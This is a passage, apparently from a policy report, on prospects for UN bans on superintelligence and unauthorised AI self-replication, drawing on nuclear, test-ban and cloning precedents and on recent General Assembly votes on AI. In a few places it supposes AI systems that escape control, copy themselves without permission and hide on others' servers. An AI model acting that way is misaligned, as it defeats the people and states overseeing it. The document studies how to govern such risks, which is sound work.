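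Opponents of nuclear weapons also pointed out that no state had used one since 1945. States that relied on deterrence answered that the circumstances that might justify using one had fortunately not arisen. Because governments were so divided on this, the Court could not conclude that they had held back out of legal duty. The argument would be weaker still for superintelligence. No state has yet been able to build it, so the fact that none has does not suggest that states think it illegal.

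The Court's final answers in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) gave both sides something to cite. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive and universal prohibition on nuclear weapons as such. They then split seven to seven on whether using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, and the president's casting vote decided that it would. But the Court could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Asking the Court about AI would carry the same risk, because opponents of a ban could spend years quoting a reply that no prohibition exists.

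### A ban that a frontier state opposes

A resolution declaring the development of superintelligence illegal would be weaker evidence of customary international law if the United States or China voted against it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, treats the degree of support for a resolution as critical in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. It considers a resolution that attracts negative votes or abstentions unlikely to reflect customary law. Abstentions therefore reduce a resolution's legal weight, even though they don't affect whether it passes. The imaginary vote of 90 to 40, with 55 abstentions, would be enough to adopt a ban but would be nearly worthless as evidence of customary law.

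It also matters which states object. To decide whether a practice is general, the Commission considers it indispensable to look at "specially affected States", those particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned by it. Identifying a customary rule on navigation, for example, requires looking at what coastal states and the states that register ships do. By this test, the practice of the United States and China would be central to any rule on frontier training.

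Countries without frontier developers can reasonably reply that they are specially affected too. The Commission notes that this status does not depend on power, and a loss of control over superintelligence could harm these countries as much as the ones that built it. That is a good reason to give weight to their views, but it cannot make up for the missing practice, because a country that could not train such a system shows little by not training one. The practice behind a rule on replication could be much broader, since many countries host servers. If most of them outlawed and shut down unauthorised copies, one frontier state's refusal to do so would count for less.

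Even if a customary rule emerged, it might not bind the state it was mainly aimed at. A state that clearly and persistently objects while a rule is forming, known as a persistent objector, is exempt for as long as it keeps objecting. The Commission leaves open how this applies to peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the prohibition of genocide, but a ban on superintelligence is far from becoming one.

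Even if the General Assembly adopted the ban by consensus, a government could then announce that it did not regard the text as a statement of law, and the International Law Commission treats such explanations as possible evidence against a rule. Support can also change before a custom has formed. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Neither vote concerned a ban, but a custom that took decades to form would have to survive many such reversals. The Commission sets no minimum period for a custom to form, though it rejects the idea of "instant custom".

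### The Security Council's stronger powers

Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, authorise force. It can also make general rules, as it did in resolution 1540 of 2004, which required every state to have laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to outlaw unauthorised replication and to give its authorities the power to shut down copies. It would apply immediately, even to countries that might take years to ratify a treaty or never ratify one.

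Such a decision needs nine votes in favour, and the United States and China could each veto it. But by long practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto, so either government could let a ban pass without endorsing it. This seems more plausible for a ban on replication than for one on superintelligence. Neither government has much to gain from AI systems that nobody controls, but both want their own developers to build more capable models. The permanent members could also use their vetoes to shape the text, for instance by insisting that a ban apply to companies but not to governments.

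When a veto blocks the Security Council, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution. The session goes directly to the plenary, which can recommend collective measures. For example, it could ask states to stop selling advanced chips to a country that refused to halt a dangerous project, but each state would decide whether to comply.

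## Earlier bans that passed through the General Assembly

The General Assembly has taken part in efforts to ban dangerous technologies since January 1946, when it adopted its first resolution, on atomic energy. Four of the five cases below concern nuclear weapons, which, like frontier AI, only a few states could build. The fifth, human cloning, is the closest precedent for banning a civilian technology before it exists.

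### Atomic energy, 1946

When the Assembly first met, only the United States had atomic bombs, though the Soviet Union was developing its own. On 24 January 1946, the Assembly created a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons and limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, with safeguards against cheating. Of the 51 member states, 47 voted in favour, none voted against and four did not vote, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946).

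The United States, the Soviet Union and four other powers had agreed on the proposal beforehand, and they kept control of the resulting commission. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946) gave seats to the members of the Security Council and Canada. The commission reported to the Council, where both the United States and the Soviet Union had a veto.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the commission in June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onward, and would inspect countries for secret activity. No permanent member could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to outlaw the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, and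 settle the controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto.

Each government had reason to reject the other's plan. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. The commission backed the American approach in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but could not impose it on Moscow. The Assembly endorsed the majority's proposals in 1948, to no effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year.

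The 47 states voted to study the problem, much as the Assembly did by consensus in 2025 when it created the Panel and the Dialogue. A superintelligence ban would avoid part of the 1946 dispute, because no state has a superintelligence to give up. But the United States and China would still have to agree whether to halt large training runs before or after inspectors were in place. A state that stopped first could be overtaken by a rival that only pretended to stop, and one that admitted inspectors first would expose its data centres to a rival that was still training.

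### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) imposed much weaker obligations on the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty lets them keep their weapons but forbids them to help others acquire any. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear work.

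The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They needed other countries to join, which gave those countries some bargaining power. The early drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. After pressure from Mexico and others, the sponsors added an article that obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

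States won further concessions when the text reached the Assembly's First Committee in 1968. The sponsors strengthened the treaty's provisions on civilian nuclear technology. According to the UN General Assembly record of the debate, they also revised the accompanying resolution to stress that all signatories had a right to peaceful nuclear energy and would be able to acquire the materials for it.

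On 12 June the Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). France abstained, and the People's Republic of China did not yet hold China's seat at the UN. Six months earlier, the Assembly had passed a procedural resolution on the same subject by 110 votes to none (UN General Assembly, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, 1967). Some of that support disappeared once states had to endorse a specific bargain, which India, Brazil and others considered unequal.

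The NPT took effect in 1970 and has since gained 191 parties, including the five original nuclear powers, according to UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2017). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own weapons. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, also built them. The treaty's promise of disarmament remains a source of conflict. The latest review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported.

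The joint drafts are an attractive model for AI because a text written together by the United States and China would probably pass the Assembly easily. But the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1968 mainly restrained other countries. A similar AI treaty, which allowed only the United States and China to build superintelligence, would leave most of the danger in place. The model is better suited to limits on autonomous replication, since neither government needs an exemption that would let AI systems escape its own control. Countries without frontier developers could ask for help with computing power or security in return for policing their servers.

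### The test ban, 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes, but not the weapons themselves. The five original nuclear powers and India, which had tested a device in 1974, were among the states that negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. India objected that the treaty contained no timetable for disarmament and could not take effect without India's ratification. The talks ended in August 1996 without consensus, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an account by a doctors' organisation that campaigns against nuclear war.

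Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, where India had no veto. In December 1995, the Assembly had already declared itself ready to return to the subject before its next session so that it could endorse a treaty, according to the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). The text went straight to the plenary, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with five abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record.

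That majority is more remarkable given that in December 1995, when France and China were still testing, the Assembly deplored all current tests by just 85 votes to 18, with 43 abstentions (United Nations, 1995). Both countries tested again in 1996, but they had finished by September, when they voted for the treaty. The resolution condemning their tests had drawn far less support than a common rule adopted after they had stopped.

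The CTBT has still not entered into force. It can do so only 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. By August 2026 the treaty had 179 parties, but nine of the 44 were missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Moving the treaty to the Assembly had overcome India's veto on adopting the text, but under the ratification rule India or any of the other 43 states could still keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

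Votes in the Assembly have not removed the obstacle. In 2025 the First Committee called for the treaty to enter into force by 168 votes to 1, with three abstentions, according to Inter Press Service's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). The United States cast the vote against, explaining that it was not currently pursuing ratification. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* notes that the United States also voted against in 2020, but that no state did in 2024.

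Even so, the treaty has probably done some good. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before its adoption and have carried out about ten since, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, because the five original nuclear powers had their own reasons to stop, including large amounts of data from past tests. In late 2025, however, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

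A preparatory commission in Vienna already runs the treaty's worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests, but the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. States that wanted an AI ban could likewise set up a technical office as soon as they had signed. The office could test whether models can replicate autonomously, or practise inspecting data centres that volunteered, before the last ratification.

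### Human cloning, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Scientists had cloned a sheep, but nobody had cloned a human baby, and almost no government wanted to defend it. Governments disagreed about research cloning, the creation of cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. The American government pushed for a ban on both, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, while the United Kingdom and other countries permitted the research and wanted to continue it.

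The Sixth Committee, which deals with legal questions, was split over a treaty on human cloning. In November 2003 it voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question for two years, as the United Nations reported. The plenary shortened the delay to one year, but the split remained. In late 2004 the committee avoided another close vote by giving up the treaty and working on a declaration instead. It approved a text in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

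The plenary adopted the declaration on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to outlaw all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The states in favour made up only 44% of the membership, and many countries with advanced biological research voted against, including China, France, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

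According to the United Nations record of the meeting, several of these governments objected to the words "human life" because readers could take them to forbid research on embryos. South Africa, which abstained, thought the language was deliberately ambiguous. It argued that research cloning aimed to protect human life and was therefore consistent with the declaration. The British delegate called the text weak and non-binding and said his country would continue to support stem cell research. Even Norway, whose law prohibited both kinds of cloning, voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus.

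The sponsors of a broad ban therefore won the vote, but holding out for it left the Assembly without a binding rule on reproductive cloning, the one practice that nearly everyone opposed. France saw a clear consensus against it, and Singapore complained that the original initiative had been "hijacked". No UN treaty on cloning has followed. Supporters of the broad ban could coherently answer that they considered research on embryos wrong in itself and that a narrow treaty might have made it look acceptable.

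An AI treaty that combined a ban on autonomous replication with a ban on superintelligence would run a similar risk. Disagreement over superintelligence could block the limit on replication, which few governments would oppose. The Global Call's example already carries some of this risk, because it joins replication to self-improvement, which developers are pursuing. Separate texts would be safer, even for a government that wanted both measures.

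A definition of superintelligence as ambiguous as the cloning text might attract votes from governments that intended to interpret it differently, but it would also give a government that voted against it an excuse to carry on. Cloning was also an easier case in one respect, because hardly anyone expected to gain money or military power from cloned babies, whereas governments and companies expect both from advanced AI.

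### The nuclear weapons ban, 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes much further than the NPT. Its parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine states that had nuclear weapons in 2017 took part in the negotiations.

The Assembly's role was to start the process. In October 2016 its First Committee approved a resolution calling a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026) describes how campaigners divided up the member states, each lobbying an assigned group. The plenary then convened the conference under the Assembly's rules of procedure, as the United Nations' *UN Conference on Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons* sets out. Absent states therefore could not block the text. Because every country had one vote, campaigners had reason to pursue small states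 as eagerly as large ones, and they could win without persuading a single nuclear power.

The conference, rather than the Assembly itself, adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The Netherlands voted against, partly because it considered the treaty unverifiable and incompatible with its NATO membership, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. Singapore abstained. The United States, the United Kingdom and France said the same day that they did not intend ever to join, arguing that the ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence.

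The conference's president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, replied that the NPT had also started with few members and that circumstances change, UN News reported. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom backed the NPT from the beginning. France and China could keep their weapons when they eventually joined, whereas the 2017 treaty would require them to destroy those weapons.

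The treaty needed only 50 ratifications, from any states, and entered into force in January 2021. By 30 November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026), but no nuclear-armed state had joined. More than 12,000 warheads remain. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reported that the parties were still seeking a way to verify disarmament when they met for their first review conference.

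Supporters value the treaty for stigmatizing the weapons, an effect that may grow slowly and is hard to measure. A superintelligence treaty of this kind would at first bind only countries that could not build superintelligence anyway. It might become more useful as the required computing power fell and more countries came close to being able to build it. A replication treaty without the United States and China could help immediately, because each party would have its own servers to police. It still would not govern whether American and Chinese developers tested and secured their models before releasing them.

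### Why the results differed

| Case | Agreement among capable states | Breadth of the ban | Condition for entry into force | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | On creating a commission, but not on its plan | All atomic weapons, with international control of civilian work | No treaty | Proposed international ownership and inspection |
| NPT, 1968 | The United States, Soviet Union and United Kingdom agreed; France and China joined in 1992 | Spread of weapons to more states | Three named states and any 40 others | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
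| CTBT, 1996 | The five original nuclear powers voted in favour; India voted against | Nuclear explosions only | 44 named states | Monitoring network in operation; on-site inspections must wait |
| Cloning, 2005 | Against reproductive cloning, but split over research | All cloning "incompatible with human dignity" | None, as a declaration | None |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | No nuclear-armed state took part | All nuclear weapons, including possession | Any 50 states | Inspections of civilian material; no complete system for checking disarmament |

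Agreement among the states with the capability seems to have mattered most, though that agreement partly depended on how much a ban required of them. The nuclear powers accepted the NPT, which let them keep their arsenals, and supported the CTBT once they had finished testing. They rejected the bans that would have disarmed them. Five cases cannot separate the effect of a narrow text from that of great-power agreement, but they give little reason to expect a frontier state to accept a broad ban just because a large majority has voted for it.

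It also proved much easier to get states to adopt a treaty than to ratify it. The more states a treaty names as required ratifiers, the more likely it is that one will refuse. If each named state had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, two states would both ratify 96% of the time, but all 44 would do so only about 41% of the time (0.98⁴⁴). In reality the decisions are not independent, since rivals often wait for each other, and the United States and China are much harder to persuade than the example assumes. The example still shows why drafters should name only the states whose absence would defeat the treaty's purpose.

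The NPT's formula is the best of the three for a ban on superintelligence. A treaty could require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other states, whichever they are. This would reassure each power that it would not be bound without the other, though either could keep the treaty from taking effect. The 2017 formula makes more sense for limits on replication. A treaty that took effect after any 50 ratifications would establish a network of countries able to warn one another and shut down copies, and the frontier states could join later.

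Verification helped most when it didn't require inspectors to control a whole industry. Instruments can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. No comparable signal reveals what a developer is training in a large training run, so a superintelligence ban would need inspectors inside data centres. That is much closer to what the Soviet Union rejected in 1946, although the data centres could keep their current owners. Replication might be easier to notice from outside, since an unauthorised copy has to run on somebody's computer, but a capable system might hide there.

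### Where the comparisons break down

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes of 1946 and 1968. A treaty between states could still control these companies, because states routinely make companies carry out their treaty obligations. NPT inspectors visit privately owned power stations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens private chemical plants to international inspection. Private ownership is more of a political obstacle to a ban than a legal one, because companies with large investments in AI can lobby their governments against ratifying it.

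A more serious difference is that AI models, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public. The usual reply is that training a frontier model still takes thousands of scarce chips, which governments can count and inspect. This argument holds reasonably well for superintelligence as long as nobody has built it. After that, one leaked copy might defeat the ban, so a treaty would have to succeed before the first superintelligence is built.

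The same reply is much weaker for autonomous replication, since models that can copy themselves may already be public. Cybercrime is a better comparison here than nuclear weapons. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a convention that requires its parties to outlaw unauthorised access to computers and to help with one another's investigations. States could apply similar duties to people who release or run a self-copying system, whether or not they intended it to spread. Cybercrime laws have not ended cybercrime, and a replication treaty would probably reduce incidents without preventing them all.

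The hardest difference to resolve concerns thresholds. It is usually possible to tell whether a country has tested a bomb, but nobody knows how to recognise superintelligence in advance. Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that nuclear rules are also unclear in places. The CTBT does not define a nuclear explosion, and President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny, according to Lederer. Negotiators have also made do with approximate thresholds. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and use that figure to decide how closely to watch a country's stocks.

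A limit on training compute would play the same part in an AI treaty, but better algorithms would soon make it too loose, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and on designs that change slowly. The CTBT still lacks the ratifications it needs after 30 years, but its definition of what it forbids is as useful now as in 1996. A treaty with a compute limit could not be delayed nearly as long unless somebody had the power to revise the limit before the treaty took effect.

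## How states have voted on AI since 2024

The Assembly has adopted several resolutions on AI since 2024, but none appears to name superintelligence or autonomous replication. The Swiss foreign ministry's record of resolutions and votes up to early June 2026, *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (Swiss FDFA, 2026), lists no AI title that mentions either. The votes are therefore only indirect evidence of how states would treat a ban. They are better evidence of which governments will let the UN deal with AI at all. The United States sponsored the first resolution, but its position on the UN's role has since changed completely.

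### Two resolutions without a vote

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 other states backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution linked AI to sustainable development and stressed respect for human rights in designing, developing, deploying and using AI.

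In one passage that resembles a red line, states pledged to "refrain from or cease" using certain AI systems, as GZERO Media's *The UN’s AI resolution* reported. The pledge covers systems that cannot be operated in line with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. States probably found it easy to accept because it largely repeats existing human rights law and lets each government judge which systems it covers. The pledge restricts only the use of AI, so a company could train a superintelligence without breaching it, provided that nobody used the system to violate human rights.

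China co-sponsored the American text, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese-led resolution that the Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote. That resolution urges wealthy countries to help close the gap in access to AI, according to Morning Star's *UN general assembly adopts Chinese resolution on equal access to AI*. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that 140 states backed it.

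The United States supported the resolution even though it was already in dispute with China over AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called on Washington to drop its planned restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. He also described the UN as the most representative and inclusive forum for governing AI. The United States could still back the resolution because it did not require the country to lift any restriction or share any particular technology.

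Both resolutions deal only with civilian AI. They show that the two states where almost all frontier developers are based could agree on general aims at the UN in 2024. They are weak evidence that either state would have accepted a limit on its own companies.

### Military AI and nuclear command

States first voted on military AI in November 2024, when the First Committee passed a draft resolution by 165 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft encouraged states to address the dangers of military AI, including arms races and miscalculation, and to help developing countries voluntarily. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and catalogue proposals for rules. The plenary adopted it that December.

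A government could vote for this text without changing anything its armed forces did. The United States supported it in 2024 but opposed a similar text a year later, after President Trump had taken office. The American delegation warned of a "global governance regime". The resolution imposed no controls, so the delegation seems to have been concerned about where the discussions might lead.

The American reversal made little difference to the vote. On 1 December 2025 the plenary adopted the second military AI resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Swiss FDFA. A large majority was willing to continue without the United States, at least on a text that called for discussion.

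Russia has voted against resolutions on AI but still taken part in the follow-up. In its contribution to the Secretary-General's report, it expressed interest in further substantive discussion of military AI at the relevant international venues. In June 2026 it set out its preferred parameters for a dialogue in a position paper (Russian Federation, 2026). Russia's choice of venue matters because some disarmament bodies work by consensus, which would give it a veto.

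The Assembly also adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of building AI into nuclear weapons command systems. It called for human control over those systems, which is the closest the Assembly has come to one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and received 49 fewer votes in favour than the general resolution on military AI did the same day.

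The United States and Russia opposed the nuclear text in committee, according to the Arms Control Association. Yet in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers may accept that principle but refuse to let the Assembly supervise their command systems, which are among their most closely guarded secrets. An American president who came to favour a limit on superintelligence might likewise prefer to agree on it with China rather than through the Assembly.

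The fall in support is still a warning for the sponsors of a ban. 44 governments abstained on the nuclear command text, even though it was not binding and concerned a danger that almost nobody defends in public. The text addressed a specific practice of a few powerful states. A resolution against superintelligence would likewise address a practice of the United States and China, and many of their allies and trading partners might abstain. With many abstentions, it could pass easily and still be poor evidence of customary law.

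### The vote on the Panel's members

The Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025, with no formal objection from the United States. On 12 February 2026, it appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2 over strong American objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The remaining 72 members did not vote.

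Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She argued that the UN should not dictate how states govern AI, and said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection of the Panel's members lacked transparency. The UN replied that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies.

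A more open selection would have answered the last complaint but not the others. Lovelace's argument that the UN should not govern AI would apply to a ban however well it was drafted. The Panel only assesses research, and an American government that considers even this an overreach would presumably object more strongly to an inspectorate with access to American data centres.

The objection did not stop the Panel, because the Assembly could appoint experts and receive their reports without American consent. A scientific body can do much of its work from published research, but an inspectorate would have to visit sites that are mostly on American or Chinese territory.

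### The Russian draft of November 2026

Nine months later, the Second Committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft on supporting the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru.

The draft has 13 points. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Sputnik reported that it also opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, and calls for developing countries to have broader access to it. Another Russian outlet, Life.ru (2026), mentioned provisions on preserving linguistic and cultural diversity. None of these reports describes a prohibition on any kind of AI system.

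China, India and Brazil voted in favour. So did Egypt, Iran and Qatar, according to the Russian site Nakanune (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, EU states, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay voted against. Apart from Paraguay and the United States, these are the kind of governments that had supported the Panel in February, yet they opposed a resolution that was titled as a measure to support it.

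EconoTimes reported that much of their opposition concerned procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. The United Kingdom pointed out that the need for a vote showed a lack of consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected more to the draft's content, which it saw as favouring particular technologies and approaches over others.

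Russia denied that its draft duplicated existing work. Dmitry Chumakov, its deputy ambassador, claimed that Western states were using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology and on development assistance. He may be partly right, because a wealthy government that does not want to pay for technology transfer may find it easier to object to the procedure. But the EU's complaint is also plausible. The Assembly had negotiated the terms of both bodies for most of a year, and a new resolution from one group of states could shift that compromise in the group's favour.

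Some states outside the Western group had reservations too. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

Accounts of the vote differ on its date and the number of abstentions. Russia's mission to the UN dated it to 24 November, while EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gave the 25th. The Russian date must be right, because Sputnik published the result at 04:49 UTC on the 25th, when it was still 23:49 on the 24th in New York. The Russian reports give 42 abstentions and EconoTimes gives 47, a difference that does not affect the result. The higher figure is probably correct, because it brings the number of states taking part to 183, the same as in a vote on sand and dust storms at the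 same meeting.

The plenary is due to vote on the draft in December, and Russia planned further consultations before then. If every state voted as it had in committee, the result would be 79 to 57, or 58% in favour. That is enough for an ordinary resolution but short of the two-thirds required for an important question. With 57 states opposed, Russia would need 114 votes in favour to reach two-thirds, 35 more than it had in committee.

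The opponents could in principle ask the Assembly to make AI governance a new category of important question. But that decision takes a simple majority, so the 79 supporters could defeat it. The 57 opponents would need to win over at least 23 of the states that abstained, if no other state changed its vote.

All the other recorded votes in the table below would have cleared the two-thirds threshold. The last column shows the share of all member states that supported each text, which matters more for its political weight.

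| Date and body | Subject | For, against, abstaining | Share of votes for and against | Share of all 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, First Committee | Military AI | 165, 2, 6 | 99% | 85% |
| December 2025, plenary | Military AI | 167, 5, 5 | 97% | 87% |
| December 2025, plenary | Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | 96% | 85% |
| December 2025, plenary | AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | 93% | 61% |
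| February 2026, plenary | Members of the Panel | 117, 2, 2 | 98% | 61% |
| November 2026, Second Committee | Support for the Panel and the Dialogue | 79, 57, 47 (probably) | 58% | 41% |

### Development votes as evidence about a ban

The 57 states that opposed the Russian draft did not necessarily oppose a ban. Norway voted against the draft two months after its prime minister helped launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, so it evidently wants more international control of advanced AI than the draft offered. The draft's sponsor and the procedure probably mattered more to such governments than any view about how far AI development should go.

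An American vote against a development resolution is even weaker evidence of the country's view on AI. In 2025 the United States and Argentina alone opposed a general resolution on information technology for development in the Second Committee, according to United Nations voting records. The United States also opposed several drafts described in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), including one on sand and dust storms, which it voted against because the text mentioned meetings hosted in Tehran. The US statement on the Panel in February is much better evidence of its view on AI, because it gave reasons that would apply to other UN bodies.

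The 79 votes in favour are just as hard to interpret. A government that wants broader access to AI might see a superintelligence ban as a way for the leading countries to keep their advantage. The MIRI draft would give some grounds for this view, since it would stop other countries from training models as large as those American and Chinese companies already have. The same government might instead welcome a ban because it would prevent a few companies from controlling the most powerful technology. The Russian draft's language on monopolies is compatible with either position.

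For autonomous replication, the conflict between access and control depends mostly on how the rule is worded. A rule against releasing AI systems that spread without permission would take very little away from a developing country. A ban on every model capable of replicating could take away open models that its universities and companies can run cheaply on their own computers. Sponsors who wanted the votes of the 79 would be more likely to get them with the first version, and would have to offer something in return for the second.

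The vote does show that states' agreement on the UN's role in AI is fragile. In August 2025 no government asked for a vote on creating the Panel and the Dialogue, but fifteen months later the committee split over a text about supporting them. Governments were still interested in AI. In September 2026, 128 delegations raised it in the Assembly's general debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

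It also suggests that a ban's sponsors matter. The American resolution of March 2024 had more than 120 co-sponsors from every region, while the Russian draft had four, all on poor terms with the West. A proposal from a mixed group such as Norway, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore would be harder to dismiss as one bloc's attempt to capture the process. It still might not win over the United States, which opposed the Panel's members even though its allies supported them.

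### Autonomous weapons

States have been trying to agree on limits to autonomous weapons longer than on limits to any other kind of AI. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Decisions in the talks require consensus, and Russia and other military powers have resisted binding rules.

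Supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2023. It adopted another in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and another in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. These resolutions express concern and keep the discussion going, but they neither ban the weapons nor open treaty negotiations.

Majorities of this size would be more than enough for the Assembly to call a negotiating conference under its own rules, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. Sponsors have held back partly because they want the countries that make autonomous weapons to take part. China has been more open than Russia to using the Assembly. In 2024 China's Fu Cong expressed support for a possible resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Oneindia, while Russia's ambassador to the UN saw no reason for further restrictions on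 military AI, 72news.ru reported.

In 2023 Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They appealed to governments again in August 2026, when no treaty was close to agreement. The talks may now take much longer. In late November 72news.ru, citing the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, mentioned in one line that UN discussions on regulating AI weapons had been postponed until 2028. The line does not identify which talks were postponed or who postponed them, so it needs confirmation from the UN or another party to the talks.

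The delay is discouraging for advocates of a superintelligence ban because a treaty on autonomous weapons would be narrower, covering only one class of military equipment. Negotiators have still spent years debating what counts as sufficient human control, and they would have to debate what counts as superintelligence in much the same way. Armies also began using increasingly autonomous weapons during the talks, which gave more governments something to lose from banning them.

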